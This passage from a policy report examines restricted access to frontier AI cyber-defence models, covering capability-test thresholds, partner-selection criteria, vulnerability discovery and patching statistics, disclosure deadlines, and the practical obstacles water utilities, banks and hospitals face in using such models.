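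A rule for AI could work in a similar way. The government might announce that it will review any model that can take over a simulated company network without human help in at least half of its attempts. It would keep the networks it uses secret so developers couldn't train a model on the answers. A developer could build its own test networks and run 40 attempts. With 34 successes, it should expect a review, and with 3, it probably shouldn't. With 21, it couldn't be sure, because the secret networks might be slightly harder or easier.

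A public threshold would be less exact than a key length, but much more useful than no threshold. OpenAI already publishes risk levels for its models. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that in browser tests the model found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI was able to report this without publishing the details of the flaws.

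A developer might try to keep a model's score just below a public threshold. Secret tests make this harder because the developer doesn't know exactly what score the government will get. Officials could also change the threshold as models improve. Foreign governments would learn from a public threshold what worries US officials, but they can already learn much of this from AISI's published tests.

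De Mooy also thinks that developers should be able to predict whether a model will be reviewed before they finish training it. A capability test doesn't allow this, because it requires a trained model. The usual alternative is a threshold for the computing used in training, which developers can estimate in advance. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.

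The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, though. More efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a small amount of extra training can change what a model will do. A limit based on the original training run would probably miss a change like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.6-Cyber. De Mooy therefore proposes using a computing limit only to decide which models need a closer look, and combining it with capability tests and checks after later training. This seems right, and it wouldn't require the government to publish the tests.

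### Secret criteria for choosing partners

There is less reason to keep the partner criteria secret than the tests. Knowing that operators must have good login security, or that makers of widely used industrial software get priority, wouldn't help a model pass the tests or an attacker break in. Anthropic has published detailed requirements for its own tiers since October. The government could do the same and still keep the names of the chosen organisations private.

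Some decisions would still be hard to explain. If the NSA wanted the pump manufacturer to have access because of secret intelligence, it couldn't publish that reason. But it could publish a general rule that classified threat information may move an organisation up the list, and report each year how often this happened. Applicants would then know what else they had to show.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political favouritism. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that government involvement could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He said this before the Anthropic directive, when the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and the company was suing to overturn the decision.

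Two weeks after Anthropic lost access to its models, the government made a request of OpenAI that let it start with 20 customers. The difference may reflect unequal treatment, or it may reflect timing. Fable was already on sale when the government learned of the jailbreak, while OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6 and could limit it without cutting off existing users. Published criteria would make it easier to judge whether officials applied the same standard to both companies.

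The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Under its proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would check the assessments, while government agencies would keep the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

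Published government criteria would also matter outside the framework, because Anthropic now reviews applications for its Specialized Access tier with the government. A firm that tests power grids can read Anthropic's requirements before it applies, but it can't find out what the government will look for.

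## What participants have found and repaired

AI models have found many more flaws than maintainers have repaired. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629 of them, about 12%. Members of Project Glasswing have published much less about the flaws in their own products.

### From a candidate to an installed patch

When a Claude model finds a possible vulnerability in open-source code, Anthropic records it as a candidate. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers check the report, then write and release a patch. They may also publish an advisory, a public notice describing the flaw. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the new version. Anthropic sends some reports to maintainers without the outside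 check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

The table counts flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) and Anthropic's update that month. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
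| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (part of the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | No figure | No figure |

The first bottleneck is checking the candidates. By November the outside firms had reviewed only 17% of them, and Anthropic had not yet passed on many of the flaws the firms had confirmed, because it lacked the staff. The confirmed flaws also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

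### What the partners reported

In May, after about a month of Glasswing, Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate lower than human testers'.

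Outsiders can't check these figures. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because many of the flaws hadn't been fixed, but it also didn't explain who had judged their severity. It gave no total for the flaws its partners had repaired, so the only signs of progress were indirect. For example, a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft expected its own patch releases to keep growing.

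Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to a Mozilla figure reported by CyberScoop. Anthropic lists Mozilla as an outside tester, not a partner. The Firefox figure is the best of the three because it counts repairs and anyone can inspect Firefox's code. But outsiders still depend on Mozilla to say which repairs resulted from using Mythos.

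Patch counts also miss some benefits. Partners use the model to check new code before release, so some flaws never reach users. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

### The open-source figures from May

Anthropic reported in its May update that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidate flaws, of which it estimated that 6,202 were serious, meaning of high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious.

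Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates and estimated that nearly 3,900 were serious flaws. This assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be serious flaws as the reviewed ones. Echo, a software security company, doubted that the reviewed group was a random sample, according to Help Net Security. If Anthropic sent out its most convincing candidates first, the true figure is lower.

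By then Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, about 14%. The 530 include 175 flaws that only the model had rated as serious and that nobody outside the projects had reviewed before Anthropic reported them, so not every figure in the series 6,202, 1,752, 1,094, 530 and 75 is a subset of the one before it. The other 355, together with 827 confirmed serious flaws awaiting disclosure, make 1,182, more than the 1,094 reported as confirmed. This is probably because the 1,094 include only flaws the model itself had first rated as serious, while reviewers upgraded some others.

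The 14% was also an early count. Anthropic's policy was to give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, and thought it had missed some that maintainers had released without an advisory. But it also acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

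Maintainers seem to have dealt with the serious flaws first. Openwall (2026), a security project that recorded the dashboard at the time, lists 1,596 flaws of all severities as disclosed and 97 as patched. Maintainers had patched only 22 of the 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2%.

### Reports have grown faster than repairs

Between May and November, the share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. The total number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no new reports.

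The early date of the May count can't explain this. All 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May had passed their 90-day deadlines by late August. Even if all 629 patches in November were for those flaws, 967 would still have had no known patch.

Some of the 967 didn't need one. Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates, which lowered three of its November totals, and the reports it sent without outside review may contain false alarms. Still, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirmed that some serious flaws had passed the deadline and that Anthropic hadn't yet published them.

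Companies can often repair their own code faster than open-source maintainers can repair theirs. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and attributed the speed to customers fixing their own code. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they receive reports from strangers on top of their other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic also made thousands of repairs inside its own systems. The public cannot check any of these internal repairs, and a small internal fix may take much less work than a patch to a library that millions of people use.

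### How much outsiders can check

In June, the well-known security researcher Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. His second criticism still applies to the partners' results.

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but even a small change to them would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't rewritten it since. This proves that Anthropic had recorded the claim, but readers need the maintainers' advisories and patches to confirm that the flaw is real and judge how serious it is.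 By November Anthropic had listed 95 of the 230 CVE records (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) issued for its findings. It holds back the others until their disclosure periods end or the issuing body publishes them.

The ledger and the dashboard have not matched well. In June VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found 27 repaired flaws in the ledger when Anthropic was claiming 88 advisories. In September its researcher Patrick Garrity found 202 in the ledger, while the dashboard listed 421. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) suspected that Anthropic had used AI to prepare the ledger and had not reviewed it enough.

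Garrity also doubted the high share of confirmed flaws, because Anthropic had withdrawn more ledger entries than it had marked as fixed. The withdrawals are weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and computes a new hash. His point about severity is stronger, because among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

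Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates tasks across computers, as critical because an attacker could control other users' tasks. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The outside firms have agreed with Claude much more often than maintainers have, in 88% of the cases they reviewed, but maintainers usually know best how people run their software. So maintainers would probably not consider all of the 1,094 flaws "confirmed as serious" in May to be serious.

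### OpenAI's results

OpenAI runs a similar programme, Patch the Planet, with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI said at the launch in June more than 30 open-source projects had agreed to take part, including cURL, Go and Python. Security engineers review the findings and help write the patches, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issue reports across 19 projects.

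By July OpenAI had counted 858 issues in 41 projects. Its teams had produced 263 patches, and maintainers had accepted 143. The accepted patches equal 17% of the issues, compared with Anthropic's 12% in November, but the two percentages have different bases. OpenAI's 858 issues still needed validation, while Anthropic's 12% is a share of the 5,087 reports it had already sent. As a share of all its candidates, Anthropic's figure is under 2%.

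The comparison still favours OpenAI's method for the projects it covers. OpenAI's projects chose to take part, the engineers delivered many findings with a tested repair, and maintainers accepted more than half of the patches. Anthropic had far more patches in total, 629 by November, but it had been working for longer and on many more projects.

OpenAI claims a much larger number for Codex Security, a product that scans customers' code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* reports more than 500,000 findings "automatically determined to be fixed" across 30,000 codebases. Software determined which findings were fixed, and the figure isn't broken down by severity, so it's of little use for comparison with patches that maintainers have released.

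### Whether the Defender Advantage Fund helps maintainers

In August Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which will give $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help secure open-source software. The grants have three purposes:

- patching known flaws in widely used projects
- automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy
- making projects resistant to whole classes of attack

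Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants. According to TNW (2026), the fund targeted the real bottleneck, patching, which had failed to keep up with discovery. The fund's stated purpose fits that description, but credits pay only for the use of a model, not for the time a volunteer spends checking whether a patch breaks something else.

Suppose a maintainer needs ten hours for each flaw: four to check the report, four to write a patch, and two to review and release it. If a grant recipient checks the report and writes a good patch, the maintainer might need only three hours and could handle about three times as many flaws. But if the recipient uses the credits to run more scans, the maintainer still needs ten hours for each flaw and has a longer queue. The fund therefore helps only if its recipients have skilled people who take over some of the work.

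The third purpose may matter most in the long run. About two thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard describe errors in how a program handles memory, such as writing beyond the end of an array. Languages that automatically check memory use prevent most of these errors, so rewriting the riskiest parts of a library in one of them could prevent hundreds of future reports. But rewriting takes years for a large project and doesn't fix the flaws already waiting for repair.

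In March the Linux Foundation (2026) also announced $12.5 million in open-source security grants from seven technology companies and AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic also offers free scans through OSS Scanner, which it launched in October. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the service as a way around the shortage of human reviewers, because participating projects receive findings as soon as the model produces them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which 85 of 97 serious findings met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

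That is a good result, but the scanner moves the checking from Anthropic's reviewers to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. It won't help the most overloaded maintainers, who have the largest backlogs.

### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish new serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other new flaws after 45 days, down from 90 days for both. It gave maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue serious flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will also shorten its deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

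Anthropic argues that secrecy protects users less than it used to, because different AI models can find the same flaw and attackers may discover it before the 90 days are up. It says it is seeing such rediscoveries more often. A public warning lets users switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks. But if the maintainers can't produce a patch in 30 days, attackers can also use the warning to find the flaw.

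Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows for some of these cases. It offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and a longer schedule can be agreed for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details. That is too short for an operator that needs months to install a patch.

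### When repairs protect organisations without access

Anthropic argues that repairing its partners' code reduces the risk for the many organisations that rely on that code, and so for billions of people. This argument is the main answer to the complaint that large companies get the best models first.

The published flaws show that the benefit can reach well beyond the large companies. One was in DHIS2, which health ministries in many countries use to manage health data, and another was in open62541, which lets industrial machines communicate with each other. Most users of these programs could not have searched them with a restricted model themselves. However, a CVE record doesn't prove that a patch is available.

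The benefit spreads most easily when one company runs the software for all its customers. When Cloudflare repairs its own network, for example, every customer is safer at once without installing anything.

A repair spreads more slowly when other products contain the repaired code. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that secures connections on billions of devices, and used it to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw. But if a town's water department has a remote sensor that contains wolfSSL, the sensor's manufacturer has to add the patched version to its own software and release an update, which the department then has to install. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting that model, the department never gets the repair.

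Shared repairs also can't fix flaws in an organisation's private code or local configuration, such as a default password that nobody changed. The organisation has to find those itself or pay someone else to.

For organisations that install updates slowly, a repair elsewhere can even increase the danger, because attackers can work backwards from a published patch. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw without the patch, and *u* the share of organisations that haven't installed the patch when attackers work it out. If attackers always work it out, and an exposed organisation is equally likely to suffer a break-in either way, the patch reduces the total number of break-ins when

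*q* > *u*

Suppose that 1,000 organisations run the program and that attackers who know the flaw break into a fifth of those exposed. If the patch reveals the flaw and 400 organisations haven't installed it, attackers break into 80. Without a patch, they would break into 200 if they found the flaw themselves. If the chance of that is 60%, the expected number of break-ins is 120, so the patch prevents 40. But only the 600 organisations that installed it benefit. For the other 400, the risk of a break-in rises from 12% to 20%.

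The figures are invented, and the model ignores later installations, but it shows why rediscovery matters so much. As more models become able to find the same flaws, *q* rises and the case for quick repair gets stronger, even for software that many people update late. The model also shows why a patch count is a poor measure of how well organisations without access are doing, since it counts each patch as one success regardless of how quickly they install it.

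### What would show that restricted access caused the benefit

A repaired flaw isn't necessarily a benefit of restricted access, because someone might have found it without it. Garrity identified 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The 2,100 repairs through Claude Security came from Opus 4.7, which was on general sale.

Mozilla's result is the best public evidence that the stronger model mattered. Mozilla found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The same organisation searched nearly the same product, which rules out many other explanations. But Mozilla may also have spent more on computing, assigned more people or improved its search tools. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* reports that critics attributed the Mythos results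 generally to large amounts of computing and good workflows.

One way to measure what restricted access added would be to run an older public model on the same versions of the code, with the same tools and budget. If Mythos found 100 serious flaws and the public model found 70 of them, restricted access would account for at most 30 discoveries, plus any time it saved on the other 70. Anthropic could run this test now on the flaws it has published.

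A fairer test would choose participants by lot before anyone had access. If 100 open-source projects met the entry requirements and the developer had room for 50, it could give those 50 the restricted model and the rest the best public model, with equal funding and engineering help for both groups. After the early-access period, researchers would compare how many serious flaws each group had repaired and how many users had installed the patches. This would work less well with companies, because many use the same software. If one company's discovery led to a patch for Windows, companies in the other group would install it too, and the comparison would understate the benefit of early access.

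Even this wouldn't show that the restriction helped, only that a better model helps defenders, who would also have received it under a general release. To justify the restriction, researchers would need to know how many attacks it prevented and how many repairs the excluded defenders would have made. They could compare attacks that used flaws from Anthropic's ledger before and after GLM-5.3 became available. If attackers started using many of those flaws only after that release, and mostly against unpatched systems, that would be good evidence that the head start had protected the organisations that repaired their software in time.

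## What critical infrastructure operators need to use access

Many of the patches that protect essential services must be installed on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. A model might find a flaw in one of these computers in an afternoon, but the operator may need months to fix it. Some operators have nobody who can check the model's report.

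### The July attacks on water systems

In late July 2026, a worker in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at the water treatment plant had stopped. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) describes how crews took the plant offline, used water stored in a tank, and restored the flow within a couple of hours by running the pump by hand. The city then learned that the failure was part of a coordinated nationwide attack on industrial technology, which officials suspected Iran of carrying out.

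ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) reported possible intrusions in at least a dozen states but no widespread disruption. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later counted more than 100 targeted water systems, all exposed to the internet (Kovacs, *CISA*, 2026).

CISA responded with guidance on reducing that exposure. A utility has to find out which of its devices outsiders can reach, then disconnect or protect them, and it doesn't need a frontier model to do this. A model could help list the devices, but many small utilities could have made their most urgent repair before Mythos existed.

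The warnings may not reach every operator. The United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to NPR, while WaterISAC, the sector's organisation for sharing threat information, has about 400 members. Some members run several systems, but most systems must be outside WaterISAC. After WaterISAC held a call for its members, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water, held a webinar open to anyone.

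### From a finding to a repair

Water, power and hospital care have to continue around the clock, so operators can't restart equipment whenever a patch arrives. If an update makes a pump controller fail, pressure in the pipes can fall and let contaminated water in. Operators therefore save many updates for planned maintenance, which may be months away.

Banks have a milder version of this problem. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) reported in May that large banks were patching some flaws in days when they might previously have waited weeks. Its sources expected that this might force banks to take systems offline more often.

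Most operators also don't own the code they depend on. Manufacturers usually keep a controller's source code private, and many controllers accept only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer. A hospital can't rewrite the software in an infusion pump. A community bank typically buys the core system that tracks its customers' accounts from one of a handful of vendors (Revell, 2026, *It's time for community banks to break free of 'core' limitations*).

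The terms of access also limit which systems an operator can test. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists Daybreak Blue as intended for systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A water utility seems to meet that condition for a pump controller it operates, but the manufacturer's licence may still forbid it to reverse-engineer the controller's software.

Old equipment may have no patch. Reuters reported that Mythos had put banks under pressure to replace software whose makers were about to stop supporting it. A water plant may run a controller for decades, long after its manufacturer has stopped supporting it. The plant then has to replace the controller or isolate it, and both cost money that the plant may need for its pipes. In an April survey by the main US water association, AWWA (2026), water professionals ranked renewing infrastructure as their biggest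 challenge, closely followed by paying for it.

Regulators decide which costs private power companies can recover through customers' bills. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that this may limit what the companies can invest in technology.

Operators may also be unable to send the model the data it needs. O’Shei (2026), in *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground*, argues that utilities and hospitals can't simply stream live data to an outside service. A controller's settings can include passwords and a map of the plant's network, and hospital logs can contain patient information. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, customers can use the models within their existing AWS environments. This helps a hospital whose records are already there, but does much less for a plant that deliberately keeps its control network off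 the internet. Such a plant could run an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 on its own machines, but it would need expensive hardware and someone to maintain it.

Staff time is probably the most common obstacle. According to Reuters, Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of low- and moderate-severity flaws at banks. If a small bank received 500 such findings and each took an hour to assess, the work would occupy one full-time employee for more than 12 weeks. The bank couldn't safely ignore the minor flaws, because Mythos is good at combining several into a serious attack. One of Reuters' sources added that small banks lack the processing power to use the model. This is a little puzzling because Mythos runs on servers belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, though the bank does need machines to test what the model finds.

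Someone also has to test each patch and accept responsibility if it fails. A manufacturer can test the patch on a controller in its laboratory, but it won't have every customer's combination of pumps, sensors and old software. A large utility may keep a spare controller for testing. A small one often has to try the patch on the equipment that supplies the town, and it is responsible to its customers whether a person or a model wrote the code.

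### Three ways to protect one water utility

Suppose a town of 3,000 people has two water operators and pays a local firm for a few hours of computer support each month. A controller starts the well pump when the tank runs low. The operators can reach the controller from home through a cellular modem, which lets them deal with alarms at night.

The modem accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, and a flaw in the controller's firmware (its built-in software) lets an intruder skip the password. Together, these two faults allow a stranger to stop the pump.

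The first option is for the town to use the model itself. An operator applies for access, copies the settings from the modem and controller, and asks the model to check them. The model would probably spot the open modem within minutes, and the town can change that setting without anyone's permission. But the operators then need a safer way to connect from home, or they will have to drive to the plant whenever an alarm goes off.

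The firmware is much harder for the town, which has only the compiled version. People can't easily read that version, and the town may have no right to analyse it. Even if the model finds the flaw, the town can only report it to the manufacturer and wait.

If the manufacturer has the model instead, its engineers can search the source code, find the password flaw, write a patch and test it on every version of the controller. All the manufacturer's customers can then install the patch. The benefit may extend well beyond the water sector. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, told NPR that the July attacks had victims in other sectors because operators of different services tend to rely on the same technology.

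But the manufacturer doesn't know about the town's open modem, and the town still has to install the patch. The operators fill the tank, switch the pump to manual control, load the new firmware and check that the pump and alarms work. If a full tank lasts ten hours at night and the job takes three, they have seven hours left to reverse a failed update.

A shared service, such as a state security team or a company that 200 towns hire together, could use the model on behalf of many utilities. Its analysts would find the open modem and might also find the firmware flaw. If 60 of the towns had the same controller, the service could send the manufacturer one report for all of them. It could change the modem settings with each town's permission and send a technician to install the patch alongside a local operator.

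A technician who visits one town per working day would need 40 weeks to reach all 200. The head start that began in April lasted just under five months for exploit-writing, or about 20 weeks. Even if the patch had been ready on the first day, one technician would have reached only about half the towns in that time, and a second technician would have helped the remaining towns more than a better model would.

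| | The town uses the model | The manufacturer uses it | A shared service uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the open modem | The town's operators | Nobody | The service's analysts |
| Who finds the firmware flaw | Perhaps the operators, if the licence allows it | The manufacturer's engineers | Perhaps the analysts, if the licence allows it |
| Who may change the modem settings | The town | The town | The service, with the town's permission |
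| Who may change the firmware | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Who installs the patch | The town's operators | The town's operators | A technician and a local operator |
| Main weakness | Too little staff time | No view of local settings | One break-in could expose many towns |

A service with logins for 200 water plants would be an attractive target for attackers, so it would need much better security than any one of the towns. It would also need separate approval from the AI developer to work for outside customers.

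A small town is probably best served when a manufacturer has access to the model and a shared service has both access and technicians. The town may then hardly need its own account. Direct access is more useful to a large operator, which may write some of its own software and employ engineers who can test a finding and act on it.

### OpenAI's $1 billion commitment

OpenAI has made the largest offer to operators with few resources. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), published on 3 September, commits $1 billion and gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The programme starts in the United States. OpenAI aims for recipients to use the money within about six months, or by early March 2027.

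Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) describes the offer as credit against OpenAI's own products. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) also includes training, technical support and partnerships in the total. OpenAI's announcement supports both readings. One passage assigns the whole sum to subsidised access, and another spreads it across access, training, support and partnerships. The difference matters to a small utility because an OpenAI engineer could help it plan a repair. Under either reading, the utility gets no cash to pay its own staff or buy a new controller.

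The value of the credits is also uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* objects that OpenAI hasn't explained what discount the $1 billion represents. Giving a utility $10,000 of free use at list price may cost OpenAI much less than that. If OpenAI offers a 50% discount instead, the utility has to spend $10,000 of its own money to receive a $10,000 subsidy.

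A week after the pledge, OpenAI promised every verified government entity access to Daybreak Blue at half the standard price, with Daybreak Red at full price. A town's water department would probably qualify as part of its local government. Other operators can request credits through an online form, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

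Few public figures on use are available. When OpenAI announced the pledge, it counted thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. This company count covers everyone already in Daybreak, including security companies and police forces, so it can't be a result of the new money. The Next Web suggests judging the programme by whether the 2,000 become 20,000. To use up $1 billion, 2,000 organisations would have to use an average of $500,000 each, and 20,000 would have to use $50,000 each.

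A count of approved organisations would still not show how many had fixed anything. When OpenAI announced further credits with Amazon on 2 December, about halfway through the six months, it did not report how much of the $1 billion operators had used, how many small operators had joined or what they had fixed.

### The sharing-centre pilot and other direct help

For small operators, the most promising part of the September announcement may be a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which provides threat information and help with incidents to thousands of public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals, schools and police forces. The pilot gives an initial group of public-sector and water defenders access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help so that they learn to check findings, decide which matter most and coordinate repairs.

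In the water-utility example, the pilot would fall between giving the town an account and having a shared service do the work, because the defenders use the model themselves but have help interpreting the results. OpenAI hopes to develop a method that MS-ISAC's wider membership could eventually use. It has not disclosed the size of the first group, as Help Net Security points out, and the announcement includes no target for repairs.

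The Next Web appears to be mistaken in describing the pilot as reaching defenders in more than 40 states. In OpenAI's announcement, that number refers to a separate meeting of utilities in early September, which had participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia. Those participants together serve more than half of the US population, but a few large companies can account for much of that total, so it shows little about small utilities.

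OpenAI had been meeting power companies since 20 July, according to Mak. At an industry meeting in Colorado, Sam Altman discussed the use of Daybreak with executives from companies including Duke Energy, Exelon, Southern Co. and NextEra Energy, which are among the country's largest power companies. The meetings may help OpenAI learn what a grid operator can and can't do with a model, but they were also sales opportunities.

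After the July attacks, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. The company says teams used this support to review code and settings, confirm flaws, develop patches and check the fixes while the water systems kept running. These tasks cover nearly all the steps from finding a flaw to repairing it. OpenAI did not report how many utilities took part, how much of the $1 million they used or how many flaws they repaired, so outsiders can't tell whether this kind of support could work for thousands of utilities.

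OpenAI's partners also announced more than 35 products and services that include OpenAI's cyber models. Operators could get these through suppliers they already use, although OpenAI says the products are for enterprises.

### The AWS credits and engineering help

OpenAI confirmed that it would fund up to $25 million in AWS credits for customers in essential services, as part of an offer that accompanied GPT-6.2 Cyber in December. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, so the full amount would cover 500 customers. The credits work only for certain Daybreak models on Amazon's Bedrock platform and expire on 31 March 2027. Hardwareluxx reports that OpenAI also vets applicants separately and requires them to attend a workshop with both companies.

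$50,000 in credits would buy far more use than a small utility needs. The program that controls a small plant might have 10,000 lines, or about 100,000 tokens. AWS lists the older GPT-5.6-Cyber at $13.75 per million input tokens and $82.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, reading the whole program once and writing 10,000 tokens of analysis would cost $2.20. Doing this 1,000 times would cost $2,200, less than a twentieth of the credits.

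The deadline could also be a problem. The slow installer in the earlier example needed eight and a half months to find a flaw, patch it and install the repair. If it started in December, its credits would expire months before it could use the model to check the finished work.

The engineering help is less clearly meant for infrastructure. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI mentioned the credits and a joint engineering service together, which could suggest that both were for essential services. OpenAI's longer account describes a general programme in which engineers from OpenAI and AWS help enterprises deploy AI projects. A utility may be able to get this help, but the announcement doesn't reserve any for utilities or give a price.

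O'Shei sees the engineers as an acknowledgement that a capable model doesn't solve deployment. He also thinks selling through Bedrock will help operators that already have AWS budgets, because they can avoid a separate purchasing process. Both points seem right, but an operator with little or no business in the cloud gains nothing from sales through Bedrock.

### What operators' associations ask for

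Community banks have made the clearest request for access. Their association, ICBA (2026), welcomed Executive Order 14409 in June and called for "equitable access to federal AI security resources". In October, ICBA announced an alliance with OpenAI that gives eligible members subsidised access to Daybreak and training from OpenAI's experts. The two organisations also plan to explore affordable ways for banks of different sizes to take part, which will matter once the subsidies end.

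These banks want more than access, and their executives are calling for regulatory standards to address the added risk of relying on outside vendors to keep up with AI, according to *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026). A security guide that ICBA published in June also emphasises checking vendors and preparing for incidents. A bank that can't change its core system has good reason to care more about how quickly its vendor repairs flaws than about having its own account. Revell, however, argues that using AI directly, through company-wide licences, could help community banks escape some of their vendors' limits.

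Small banks already get some indirect help. Reuters reported that the large banks with Mythos were sharing data on their findings with banks that had no access. This works best when both banks use the same software. It also leaves small banks dependent on what their larger competitors choose to share.

The evidence for hospitals is weaker. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) wrote to senators in January to support a bill on cybersecurity at rural hospitals. But this was three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the letter is not evidence of whether hospitals want restricted models.

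The water association, AWWA, has asked mainly for help other than access to AI models. After the attacks, it said that success depended on timely threat information, technical expertise, continual training and money. It then wrote to the leaders of Congress on 5 August, and its summary of the letter lists federal funding, training for utilities of all sizes and support for WaterISAC, but not model access. OpenAI's training could meet part of this need, and the MS-ISAC pilot comes closest to meeting it.

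AWWA also wants Congress to add cybersecurity to a federal programme of "circuit riders", travelling specialists who help rural water systems. These specialists could do the technician's job in the water-utility example. A circuit rider with access to a model could check a town's settings and help change them on the same day.

Finally, AWWA supports national minimum cybersecurity requirements for water utilities. It favours a bill that would have an independent organisation develop the rules under EPA oversight. It wants the rules to allow for differences in size, since a town with two operators can't run a security programme like New York City's. Even a simple rule against leaving pump controls open to the internet would have addressed the weakness CISA warned about in August.

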